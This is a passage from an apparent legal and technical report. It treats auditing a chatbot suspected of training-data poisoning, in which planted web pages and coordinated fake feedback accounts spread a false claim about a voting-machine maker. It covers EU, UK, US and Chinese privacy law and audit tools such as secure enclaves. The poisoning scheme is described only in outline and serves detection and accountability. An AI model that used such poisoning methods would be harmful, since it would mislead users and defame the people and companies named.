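But a random sample is much better for estimating how often something happens than for finding rare cases. Twenty million conversations would give a good estimate of how often ChatGPT quotes a newspaper. If the developer in our case had 20 billion logs, though, a sample of that size would probably contain none of the 60 suspicious conversations. The auditor would also need a targeted search, preferably with search rules it wrote itself.

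A European court would have to examine OpenAI's alternative, a filtered search, more closely. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (C-268/21, 2023), a construction company sued a client for payment. The client disputed the hours worked and wanted the company's staff register as evidence. The Court of Justice held that a national court must consider whether less intrusive evidence would be enough and whether to order safeguards such as pseudonymisation. The full sample might still have passed that test, because a filtered search wouldn't have provided the same evidence.

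An American order also isn't a legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR, which covers only obligations under EU or member state law. An Irish subsidiary that received an order like Wang's would need another legal basis for preserving its users' chats, probably legitimate interest.

### Inspecting the training data

The plaintiffs also searched OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI had set up for them. They could look for their articles without taking a copy of the dataset or needing to know who else had written for it.

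In November 2024 the *Times* told the court that OpenAI had erased some of the newspaper's search results. OpenAI replied that the *Times* had requested a change to one machine, and that the change had wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive but no actual data had been lost. On either account, the inspectors had to repeat work because they depended on a machine that the other side maintained. An auditor in that position should keep its own record of each search and have the right to export its notes, as long as it removes personal data first. Tools that let an auditor search the data without seeing it could reduce the privacy risk further, but the auditor would still depend on the developer.

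### Researchers' access to platforms

Article 40 of the DSA gives approved researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they don't have to sue for it. Their research must address systemic risks, such as threats to elections. They must also belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator, which sends the platform a request if it approves the project.

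The platform can ask the regulator to change the request only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that giving access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request. Users' privacy isn't a ground for changing the request, but the law deals with it earlier by requiring researchers to show that they need the data and can protect it.

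A separate rule covers public data, such as posts and view counts. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The AI Act gives researchers no comparable right. A panel of independent scientific experts can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and the AI Office can use outside experts. But a university can't apply for access to training data on its own initiative. To study the voting-machine campaign, it needs the developer's consent. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act might help if a chatbot's search function is a designated search engine, but a researcher would still have to show why studying that service's risks required the model's training data.

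### Which refusals does privacy law require?

Developers may refuse an auditor's request for several reasons and describe them all as privacy concerns. The table distinguishes these reasons for some requests that could arise in the voting-machine case.

| Request | Does privacy law require a refusal? | What else could explain one? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office wants the documentation on data sources | No | Nothing that excuses it; officials must keep trade secrets confidential |
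| The Irish regulator wants the 60 users' records | No | A dispute over whether it needs them |
| A university wants coded ratings for a study | Usually not, with a legal basis and safeguards | Choice; fear of bad publicity |
| An auditor wants the addresses of the 250 pages | Rarely | Trade secrets; fear of copyright claims |
| A journalist wants the proportions of each type of training data | No | Trade secrets |
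| The voting-machine maker wants the users' names | Usually, unless it needs them for a legal claim | Wish to keep customers' trust |
| A campaign group wants all conversations about elections | Yes | Cost |

The mixture of data behind a successful model is valuable, so protecting trade secrets can be a good reason to refuse a journalist or a competitor. It is a weaker reason to refuse an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. When someone requests their own data under the GDPR, a company can't withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) that the company must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

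An auditor can test a privacy objection by asking for the same information without the personal data. If a developer won't release its feedback logs, the auditor could ask how many of the accounts that rated the false claim were created each week. If the developer won't share page addresses because some belong to personal blogs, it could share the rest. A developer whose only concern is privacy should usually be able to agree, if the groups are large enough that nobody can pick out an individual. If it still refuses, it should have to give another reason.

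## How do the rules differ in Britain, the United States and China?

Other countries' laws can apply to the voting-machine case alongside the GDPR. Suppose that 15 of the 60 accounts belong to people in the EU, 10 to people in Britain, 30 to Americans and 5 to people in mainland China, where a local subsidiary offers the chatbot. The 3 annotators work in Leeds, San Diego and Chengdu. In each country, the developer has to ask whether it may keep the records, whether it may reuse them to investigate, and whether it may identify the contributors.

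### Britain: no balancing test when investigating crime

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. The rules on how long to keep data are much the same, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a legal basis, the "recognised legitimate interest", which took full effect on 5 February 2026. A company relying on it doesn't have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, although it would have to in the EU. It must still show that the processing is necessary, and people can object.

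But the interest must be on a fixed list in Annex 1, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added to the British GDPR. The list covers national security, public security and defence, emergencies, crime, the safeguarding of vulnerable people, and requests from bodies that need the data for a public task. It doesn't include repairing a chatbot or network security. The Act treats network security as an example of an ordinary legitimate interest, so the balancing test still applies to it. The developer's best chance of avoiding the test is therefore to show that it is detecting, investigating or preventing crime.

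According to the ICO's *Crime condition*, this includes fraud against organisations. The processing must be targeted, proportionate and "more than just useful". In one of the regulator's examples, an insurer follows industry practice in choosing signs of fraud, and its investigators then review the claims that show them. The developer could similarly decide in advance to review accounts created within the same hour that rated the same answers in the same order.

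The condition also lets companies volunteer evidence to the police. For example, a shop owner can hand over footage of a shoplifter after obscuring the other customers. But in the EU, a commercial company generally can't treat helping the police as its own legitimate interest.

### Is planting data a crime in Britain?

The ICO expects that it will usually be obvious whether a purpose falls within the crime condition, but it isn't obvious for data poisoning, because the answer depends on how and why someone planted the data. Publishing a false story isn't a crime in itself, and England abolished criminal libel in 2010.

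Breaking into the developer's server to alter a dataset is clearly an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The same Act covers unauthorised acts intended to make data on a computer less reliable, which might include the coordinated ratings. The developer invited people to rate answers, but consent of this kind can be limited. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to his former employer. The High Court held, under an earlier version of the offence, that the company's consent to receive email didn't extend to messages sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could argue that the developer's invitation didn't allow one person to vote 20 times under different names. The defence would reply that the person used the feedback button as the developer designed it each time.

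The argument is weaker for the 250 pages. Their authors wrote on their own sites, and the developer's crawler came and fetched the text.

Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person who dishonestly makes a false statement, even to a machine, can be guilty of fraud if they intend to gain money or property or to cause someone else a loss. This could apply to a rival that planted the story to win the voting-machine maker's contracts, or to an annotator who took payment for rankings she knew to be false. It wouldn't apply to someone who believed the story. The National Security Act 2023 also makes some foreign interference in British politics a crime, but a story about voting machines may have little effect on British elections because voters mark paper ballots.

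The crime condition therefore suits a hacked server, paid-for rankings or a network of fake accounts much better than a website that publishes strange opinions. The developer needn't prove an offence before starting the audit, because the condition covers detecting crime, but it should be able to name the offence it suspects.

If it can, two problems from EU law become easier. The ICO treats suspicions and allegations as criminal offence data, which settles a question the Court of Justice has left open, and says a company that meets the crime condition will probably also meet a condition for handling such data. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 also lets a company avoid notifying suspects if doing so would be likely to prejudice the detection of crime.

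Political opinions remain difficult because the developer still needs an Article 9 exception, and none of the exceptions fits model development neatly. In *Mind the gap*, an October 2026 comparison of British and EU expectations, Jameson calls special category data a known problem without a solution.

### Reusing data in Britain, and commercial research

Britain has kept the five compatibility factors, but Article 8A, also added by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, lists purposes for which a company can skip them, such as investigating crime. The ICO's *Crime compatibility condition* gives the example of a company that keeps a sign-in system for health and safety, then uses it to check whether an employee accused of assault was on site that day. The developer could likewise investigate suspected fraud using login records it kept for billing.

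Another listed purpose is ensuring that data processing complies with the data protection principles, which include accuracy. If the 250 pages accused the voting-machine maker's chief executive by name, the developer could argue that it was tracing the pages to correct inaccurate personal data. If they accuse only the company, the argument fails, because the accuracy principle protects only people.

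The rules are stricter for data that the developer collected with consent. According to the table in the ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse*, scientific research on such data isn't automatically compatible with the original purpose, so a university would need users' fresh consent to study their chats. A crime investigation can go ahead without fresh consent if the developer can't reasonably be expected to ask for it, as would usually be the case with a suspected fraudster.

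Britain defines research more broadly. The law covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", including commercial work. The ICO's draft guidance, *What is research related processing?* (2026), sets four criteria: a scientific objective, a scientific method, real uncertainty about the result, and knowledge that others could use. A company doesn't have to publish its findings. In the draft's example, a maker of facial recognition software investigates why its algorithm is less accurate for some groups of people, and the ICO accepts this as scientific research.

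An internal study of why a chatbot absorbs planted claims could qualify as research in the same way, although it would probably fail the EDPB's draft test. Tracing a single claim with a standard tool probably wouldn't qualify, because the ICO's draft counts it against a project if a skilled professional could easily achieve the result with public information. The draft also counts it against a project if personal information is used to make decisions about the people concerned, so the developer couldn't describe suspending 10 British accounts as research. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft in May 2026.

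The ICO's latest expectations of AI developers are more general. It expects them to identify a legal basis for training, explain what they do, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ten companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have made or promised improvements. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which regulations have required since 12 May 2026 (Digital Watch, *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*). The code could usefully settle whether protecting a model from poisoning can count as preventing crime.

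### California: security and debugging

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, so the rules depend largely on the state. The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to larger businesses that handle Californians' data, and it excludes most information that people have lawfully made public. The developer can therefore keep and search most of the 250 pages without breaching the Act.

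The Act does cover the Californian users' ratings and the San Diego annotator's records. A business may collect, use and keep only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purposes it disclosed when it collected the data, or for another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. Californians can ask a business to delete the data it collected from them. Two of the exceptions to this right are useful to an auditor.

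The first covers "security and integrity", which the Act defines to include resisting "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal actions" and helping to prosecute those responsible. This is wider than Britain's crime condition because it covers deceptive actions that may not be crimes, such as using twenty fake accounts to praise a false answer.

The second exception covers debugging, which means identifying and repairing errors that impair a product's existing intended functionality. A chatbot that accuses an innocent company of fraud has such an error, and the developer may need the ratings to find its cause. California's privacy regulations also support this reuse, because they describe a strong link between providing a service that someone requested and repairing errors in it. That link favours treating the reuse as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the ratings. The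 debugging exception fits repairing the model better than it fits pursuing whoever planted the claim, for which the developer would rely on the security exception.

The developer can lose this freedom by promising not to reidentify data. In California, data count as "deidentified", and so fall outside most of the Act, only if the business publicly commits not to reidentify them. If a developer replaces account numbers with codes, keeps the key and calls the result deidentified, it can't later use the key to unmask an account. It would do better to acknowledge that the codes are personal information.

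The investigator's notes are also personal information. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see the inferences a business has drawn about them, even from public sources. State regulations in force since January 2026 require a business to do a risk assessment before it uses automated systems to infer a contractor's performance from systematic observation. A program that checks for suspicious rankings by an annotator could well fall under this rule.

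Identifying an anonymous blogger usually means asking a court to order the web host to reveal the name. American courts protect anonymous speech, and many require evidence before they will order this. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a Delaware councilman wanted the identity of someone who had insulted him online. The state's supreme court refused because he hadn't produced enough evidence to support a defamation claim. The voting-machine maker would need stronger evidence than he had, and showing that a page influenced a chatbot wouldn't be enough.

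### The other states, and Maryland's stricter rule

Most other states with general privacy laws follow a model close to Virginia's. These laws let companies use data to prevent, detect or respond to fraud and "malicious or deceptive activities", to investigate those responsible, and to repair technical errors. The processing must still be necessary and proportionate, and the company has to show that the exception applies. The laws generally don't cover people acting as workers, so an annotator in Virginia would have less protection than the one in San Diego.

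Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to data processing since April 2026, lets a company collect only the personal data reasonably necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the person requested. Under the GDPR's minimisation rule, the developer can justify keeping login times by declaring a legitimate purpose, such as detecting poisoning. Declaring that purpose doesn't help in Maryland, because the user requested a chatbot and investigating poisoning isn't part of that request.

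The developer can reply that protecting the chatbot from manipulation is part of maintaining it, and it can also rely on Maryland's exception for security and deceptive activity. Both arguments seem good enough for coded ratings and login times. Maryland is tougher on sensitive data, such as religious beliefs and ethnic origin, which a company may collect or process only where strictly necessary for the requested product. Neither Maryland nor California lists political opinions as sensitive, so the main problem in the European analysis hardly arises in either state, although California does list philosophical beliefs.

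### When the FTC orders a company to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. In 2024 it warned AI companies that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to cover data they already hold could be unfair or deceptive. So a developer that promised to delete feedback after 30 days can't simply decide to keep it for investigations.

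The FTC's remedies can also destroy the evidence an audit needs. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete the pictures from closed accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. The FTC's 2023 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, required the company to delete customers' images and any algorithms built from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

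If the FTC found that the chatbot's developer had trained on users' chats after promising not to, and imposed a similar order, the developer would have to delete the 60 conversations and the model. It could still search the crawl for the false claim, but it could no longer calculate influence scores for that model or test whether removing the 250 pages made the model less likely to repeat the claim. An outside auditor holding a copy might have to delete it too.

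The FTC has good reason to be strict, because these orders are meant to stop a company from profiting from data it should never have used, and a copy kept "for audit" could easily end up back in a product. Its orders commonly let companies keep material that a government agency requests or that they must preserve for a lawsuit, but those exceptions don't cover a private audit. Since most of the orders are settlements, the developer could ask to place the model with an independent custodian for a few months, with access only for testing. It could also ask to keep page addresses, crawl dates and dataset fingerprints.

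A deletion order is hard to carry out without provenance records. The company has to work out which models it built from the forbidden data, including any it trained on another model's output. If it can't tell, it may have to delete models that never used the data.

### China: records of sources are part of the rules

Chinese law does more than the other systems to make developers keep the records needed for tracing. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Developers must use training data from lawful sources and work to make it accurate. They must also give annotators clear rules, train them and check samples of their work. If the authorities ask, a developer must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data and how it labelled the data.

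Three national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 fill in the details. One sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, another covers the data for pretraining and fine-tuning, and the third covers annotation. They are formally voluntary, but a developer that ignores them risks trouble when it registers its service. The basic requirements call for different evidence for each route into the dataset:

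- collection records for data that the developer gathers itself;
- a licence for open-source data;
- a valid contract for data it buys;
- a record of the user's permission for chats and other user input.

The standards call for different people to label the data and to review the labels. The Chinese subsidiary therefore needs to know who did each job, and it could compare the Chengdu annotator's rankings with the reviewers' decisions.

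These rules mainly target illegal content, and their quality checks aren't designed to catch a small campaign of planted pages. The standards developed from a 2024 technical document that calls for people to check at least 4,000 random items of training data. A sample that small would almost certainly miss all 250 pages, so the source records would be far more useful for finding them.

By contrast, the *Personal Information Protection Law* (2021) limits collection of personal information to the minimum that the purpose needs and storage to the shortest necessary period. The *Interim Measures* also forbid developers to keep identifiable chat records unlawfully. The two sets of rules can coexist if the developer keeps detailed records about sources and fewer about people, but some records fall under both. For example, a record that the user of account 17 allowed training on their chats is both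 evidence of a lawful source and personal information.

Reusing data is harder in China than in Europe in one respect, because the Chinese law has no general basis for legitimate interests. If the subsidiary collected ratings with consent, it needs new consent for a new purpose unless another basis applies. The most promising alternative is legal duty. The *Interim Measures* require a developer that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. If users misuse the service for illegal activities, the developer must warn, restrict or suspend them, keep the relevant records and report the misuse. An investigation that serves these duties needs no consent, although one into a false but lawful story might.

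The subsidiary may make reasonable use of information that people have lawfully published, unless they object. It needs their consent if the use would greatly affect them, as accusing a blogger of running a propaganda campaign surely would.

Finding out who holds the 5 accounts would be easy, because Chinese rules require many online services to verify their users' identities and network operators to keep logs for at least six months. Investigators could use these records to identify a sincere critic of the government as easily as a propagandist, and the developer may have to report what it finds. So the case for keeping names from investigators is, if anything, stronger in China than in Europe, even though Chinese law does less to prevent investigators from learning them.

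### One corpus, several laws

| | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the records? | While the purpose requires it | Yes for security and repair; Maryland ties collection to the requested service | Source records expected; network logs for six months; chats only as long as necessary |
| Reuse them? | Yes for crime; otherwise a compatibility test | Usually, unless the developer promised otherwise | New consent, unless a legal duty or another basis applies |
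| Identify contributors? | No balancing test if investigating crime | Often for deceptive accounts; courts protect anonymous authors | Accounts often verified already; needs a legal basis |
| Particular risk | Planting data may not be a crime | An FTC order may destroy the evidence | The evidence may be unable to leave the country |

The developer can't sort its crawl by country. A single page may have an author in Lyon, quote an official in Ohio and carry comments from Leeds, and nobody can check 3 billion documents for that. Following the strictest law everywhere doesn't solve the problem, because the laws are strict about different things. China expects permission records that a European developer might prefer to delete, and an American regulator might order the developer to destroy data that an Irish investigation still needs. The most workable approach is to keep web addresses, dates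 and fingerprints for the whole crawl, and to apply local rules to accounts and workers, whose location the developer usually knows.

A campaign can cross borders, though, so the investigators will want to combine their records. The Irish subsidiary can send personal data to Britain fairly freely, because the European Commission has accepted Britain's level of protection. It can also send data to American companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. To send data to China, it would need another safeguard, usually standard contract clauses, and an assessment of whether Chinese law undermines them. Letting someone view the data from abroad also counts as a transfer, so the same rules would apply if an engineer in Chengdu opened the case file on a server in Dublin. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open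 European users' data remotely and the company hadn't shown that the data had equivalent protection there.

Britain's test for approving other countries is slightly looser. According to the explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the other country's protection, taken as a whole, must be "not materially lower" than Britain's.

China and the United States also restrict data exports to each other, partly by volume. Since 2024, China has let most companies send non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people abroad each year without a government assessment, an approved contract or certification. A 2025 US Justice Department rule restricts access by Chinese companies and staff to bulk data on Americans, including linked identifiers (such as email and IP addresses) for more than 100,000 people. Sixty accounts are far below both limits, but a scan of everyone's feedback logs could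 easily exceed them.

The developer could therefore run the scan separately in each country and move only the suspicious records. But 5 accounts in China may look ordinary until someone compares them with 30 in America. The local teams could look for matches by exchanging IP addresses coded with the same secret key. However, a team with the key could calculate the codes for all 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common type and work out which address each code represents, so privacy law would probably still treat the codes as personal data.

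Lawsuits make the conflict worse. Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval. If the voting-machine maker sued in the United States and demanded the records of the 5 Chinese accounts, the subsidiary would need Beijing's permission to hand them over. The American court could order disclosure without waiting for Beijing's answer, because the Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a foreign law against disclosure doesn't prevent such an order. The developer could then have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

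## Can an auditor get answers without seeing the data?

Many of the legal problems with audits arise because the auditor reads people's records or takes copies of them, sometimes across a border. Secure enclaves, private set intersection and hash commitments let an auditor get some answers without doing either. They work best when the auditor already knows exactly what to ask.

### Running the auditor's code in a secure enclave

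A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that runs agreed code on data that neither the computer's operator nor the auditor can otherwise read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the sealing works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a key that encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops.

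Suppose a university wants to know whether the 60 accounts in the voting-machine case act together. The developer won't hand over its feedback logs, and the university doesn't want to reveal exactly how it detects coordination. Adapted to this case, the procedure Trask and colleagues describe would go roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on a question and on what may leave the enclave, such as the size of each group of accounts that share an IP address and a creation hour.
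2. The university writes a program and tries it out on made-up logs with the same layout as the real ones.
3. Both sides review the program and approve it. If the university wants to hide part of it, a checking tool can confirm that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. One side starts the enclave. The chip takes a fingerprint (a hash) of the software it has loaded and signs it. Each side compares this with the fingerprint it expects, which it can work out by building the same software from its public source code. This check is called remote attestation.
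5. If the fingerprints match, the developer sends in the logs and the university sends in its list of suspects, both encrypted.
6. The enclave runs the program, releases the approved result and shuts down.

The university then learns, for example, that 22 of the 60 accounts form one group, without having seen a single conversation.

### What the pilots tested

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this kind of work, ran a pilot in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for confidential material. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transfer and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that,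 and people spent the rest reviewing and approving.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that the next pilot used real secrets. Outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing the model's parameters, and Google did not see their questions. The evaluators were AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed. The test ran on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing.

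Their technical report is more cautious than the announcement. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every layer of the software to check its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company under evaluation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the set-up, but an auditor who suspects a developer of hiding something probably shouldn't accept it.

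Both pilots put secret questions to a model, whereas a training-data audit would search the developer's records. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a closer precedent, OpenMined's 2023 work with the video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers used private data on which videos the platform had shown people. OpenMined ran similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn.

The cost depends heavily on the hardware. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU, and ran three standard tests on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores outside it, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave slightly more than doubled the cost of using the same number of cores, and the lack of a GPU accounted for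 most of the remaining difference. Their design also publishes a signed record that ties each result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data, so the developer can't later attach a good result to a different model.

Searching text for the 250 pages doesn't need a GPU, so doubling the computing required would be tolerable. A crawl of 4.6 trillion tokens is very roughly 18 terabytes, which an enclave reading one gigabyte a second would finish in about five hours. Retraining a large model without the 250 pages would be much harder because it takes many GPUs working together. Trask and colleagues leave enclaves that span many machines to future work.

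### Attacks on enclaves

In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The attacker needs access to the machine and places a device between its processor and memory. The first two attacks worked only on an older type of memory, but SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail worked on the newer type and against the latest Intel and AMD enclaves. TEE.fail also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPU enclaves, which relies on those processors. An attacker who can forge an attestation can convince an auditor that the agreed program is running when it isn't.

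AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because the product is not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

That reply is reasonable for a customer renting a machine from a large cloud company, which has little to gain from attacking its customers. It is much less reassuring if the developer runs the enclave in its own data centre, because the developer then has physical access and a possible motive. The university should insist on a third party's machines, though even that may not be enough. Tom's Hardware describes a 2026 attack on AMD enclaves that a malicious cloud host could carry out with software alone.

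Ordinary mistakes can also make an enclave insecure. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems that the security firm found in the enclave system WhatsApp uses to summarise private messages. Eight were serious and could have let attackers get round the privacy guarantees. An audit program written for a single investigation would probably get much less scrutiny than WhatsApp's system.

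The parties could run the same audit on enclaves from two manufacturers and compare the results. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes a forged result harder to pass off but means the data can leak from either machine. That trade-off is good for a public list of web pages, but probably not for the conversations of 60 users.

### Checking 40 domains against the crawl

If the university only wants to know which of the 40 suspect domains are in the developer's crawl, it can use private set intersection instead of an enclave. The university learns which domains are on both lists, without showing the developer its own list or seeing the rest of the crawl. The university wants to keep its list private because the developer could delete those sites before the check, and the developer doesn't want to reveal everything it crawled.

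Exchanging fingerprints of the domain names wouldn't work, because there are only a few hundred million registered domains. Either side could fingerprint all of them and look up the other's list. The usual solution adds secret numbers. In this toy version, a public rule turns one suspect domain into the number 4, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23:

1. The university picks a secret number, 3, and calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. It sends 18 to the developer.
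2. The developer picks its own secret, 5, and calculates 18⁵, which leaves 3. It sends 3 back.
3. The developer also raises each of its own domains to the power of 5. If the suspect domain is in its crawl, 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves 12, and it sends 12 in a shuffled list with the others.
4. The university raises every number on that list to the power of 3. For this one, 12³ = 1,728 leaves 3, which matches the number from step 2.

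The match appears because the order of the secrets makes no difference: (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ. Real systems use much larger numbers, so nobody can feasibly do the equivalent of working backwards from 18 to 4. The university learns which of its 40 domains occur in the crawl and how many domains the crawl covers, while the developer learns only that the university asked about 40 domains. If the crawl covers 50 million domains and each number takes 32 bytes, the developer's list is 1.6 gigabytes, which is easy to send. Google used a similar technique in 2019 to check people's logins against more than 4 billion leaked ones.

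Private set intersection would also be a safer way to match suspects' IP addresses across countries, because the American and Chinese teams wouldn't have to share a key. Each team would have its own secret, so a team could test only the addresses it submitted, and the other team could limit the number of submissions.

However, the method depends on both parties using honest lists. The developer could leave out a domain it finds embarrassing. The university could add the personal blogs of 40 activists without the developer knowing, so an ethics board or regulator should approve its list first. The method also misses a site that has moved to a new address, and a match shows only that the crawl included something from that domain. If the developer published the searchable list of scraped pages that the EDPB recommends, the university could look up the domains there.

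### Fixing the dataset in advance

A hash commitment makes it harder for the developer to change its data after a dispute begins. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the dataset before training. If it later changes even one character of the data, the fingerprint no longer matches.

If a developer published a single fingerprint of 3 billion documents, it would have to show someone the whole dataset to prove that it contained one document. A Merkle tree avoids this. With four documents, A, B, C and D, the developer fingerprints each one, then fingerprints the fingerprints of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and finally fingerprints those two results together. It publishes only the last fingerprint, called the root. To prove that C was in the dataset, it shows the auditor C, the fingerprint of D, and the joint fingerprint of A and B. The auditor repeats the calculation and checks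 that the result matches the published root.

A proof for one document among four therefore needs two hashes, and each doubling of the dataset adds one more. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a proof for one document among a billion needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. A proof for one of the 3 billion documents in the voting-machine case would need 32 hashes.

Suppose the voting-machine maker sues, and the developer blames a web page that the host site has since deleted. The developer can produce its copy of the page with the 32 hashes. If the page and hashes together produce the root that the developer published before the dispute, the developer can't have invented the page afterwards.

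Before an enclave starts searching, it can recalculate the root from the data it receives and compare it with the developer's commitment. This stops the developer from supplying a copy without the 250 pages. The same check would let the auditor trust the developer's list of domains.

To comply with privacy law, the developer should add a long random number to each document before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, if a neighbouring document is short and predictable, such as a name and phone number, an auditor could guess its text and test the guess against its fingerprint. If someone later has their page erased, the developer deletes the page and its random number. The root stays valid, and the remaining fingerprint can't be used to test guesses.

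However, a commitment can't show that the developer obtained the data honestly. A developer could write a false page itself, label it with somebody else's address and commit to it. The commitment also can't restore a deleted page, because nobody can reconstruct the text from the fingerprint. If someone else still has an identical copy, the fingerprint can confirm the match.

### Proving what the model learned from

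The developer could also commit to one dataset and train on another. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check for this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which introduced the term "proof of training data". The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and commits to the data, their order and the random choices in training. For some of the intervals, a verifier repeats the training from the saved copy at the start and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. The verifier can also test whether each copy does unusually well on the text it was supposedly just trained on, since models do better for a while on text from recent training.

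Repeating a sample of the training intervals takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, but it is a poor way to find a few planted pages. If the developer trained on 250 undisclosed pages within one interval, a verifier who repeated 1% of the intervals would have a 99% chance of missing them. The verifier also has to see the data and the model.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove that last requirement. They show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data that went into it. Schnabl and colleagues mention an early proposal by Sun and Zhang, also from 2023, for proving that training data is legitimate. In 2024 Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and Papadopoulos introduced Kaizen, which proves that a committed dataset produced a committed model. Checking the proof takes 130 milliseconds, however long the training took.

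Producing the proof is the slow part. For an image model with 10 million parameters, Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of 16 images. One pass through 50,000 images would take 3,125 steps, or more than a month. A chatbot has hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters and trains on trillions of tokens, so proofs would have to become vastly faster to produce before a developer could use them for a whole training run. For now, an enclave that signs a record of the training is more realistic, although the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer as well as the mathematics.

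### What if nobody knows what to look for?

All of these tools require someone to write down a question first, but investigators often begin without one. They might notice that several pages share an odd spelling mistake, search for it, find another 30 pages, and see that those pages also carry the same advertising code. They couldn't have written a program to look for the spelling mistake before reading the pages.

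Made-up data don't help with this, because they contain only the patterns that somebody thought to put in. The auditor could submit one small program after another, but both sides have to approve each one. At the pace of the 2024 pilot, 100 follow-up questions would take about 47 hours of joint calls. Approving a broad program in advance would be quicker but would let more data out, which would defeat part of the purpose.

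A language model inside the enclave could read some of the data for the auditor. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system in which a model sorts users' records into categories and only counts with added noise leave the enclave. An auditor could use a similar system to learn what the accounts in a suspicious group have in common. But noisy counts alone may not reveal a campaign of 60 accounts among millions of honest ones.

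In a serious investigation, somebody will probably have to look at some of the raw data. A small team could read the 250 pages and a few coded conversations in a secure room, describe the pattern it found, and then use an enclave to search everything else for it. That would expose a few hundred records instead of millions. If the team works for the developer, though, the auditor has to trust it not to overlook anything embarrassing.

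Missing records are a bigger obstacle. If the developer detached the 60 ratings from their accounts, an auditor can't determine whether they came from one person, even with an enclave.

### Does privacy law apply inside the enclave?

Searching personal data in an enclave is still processing under the GDPR, even if no human reads the data, so the developer has to meet the same conditions as for any other search. Because an enclave exposes less about people, it strengthens the developer's case on the necessity and balancing tests, but the developer still has to pass both. CNIL lists trusted execution environments (another name for enclaves) among the measures to consider when designing an AI system, alongside methods that compute on encrypted data.

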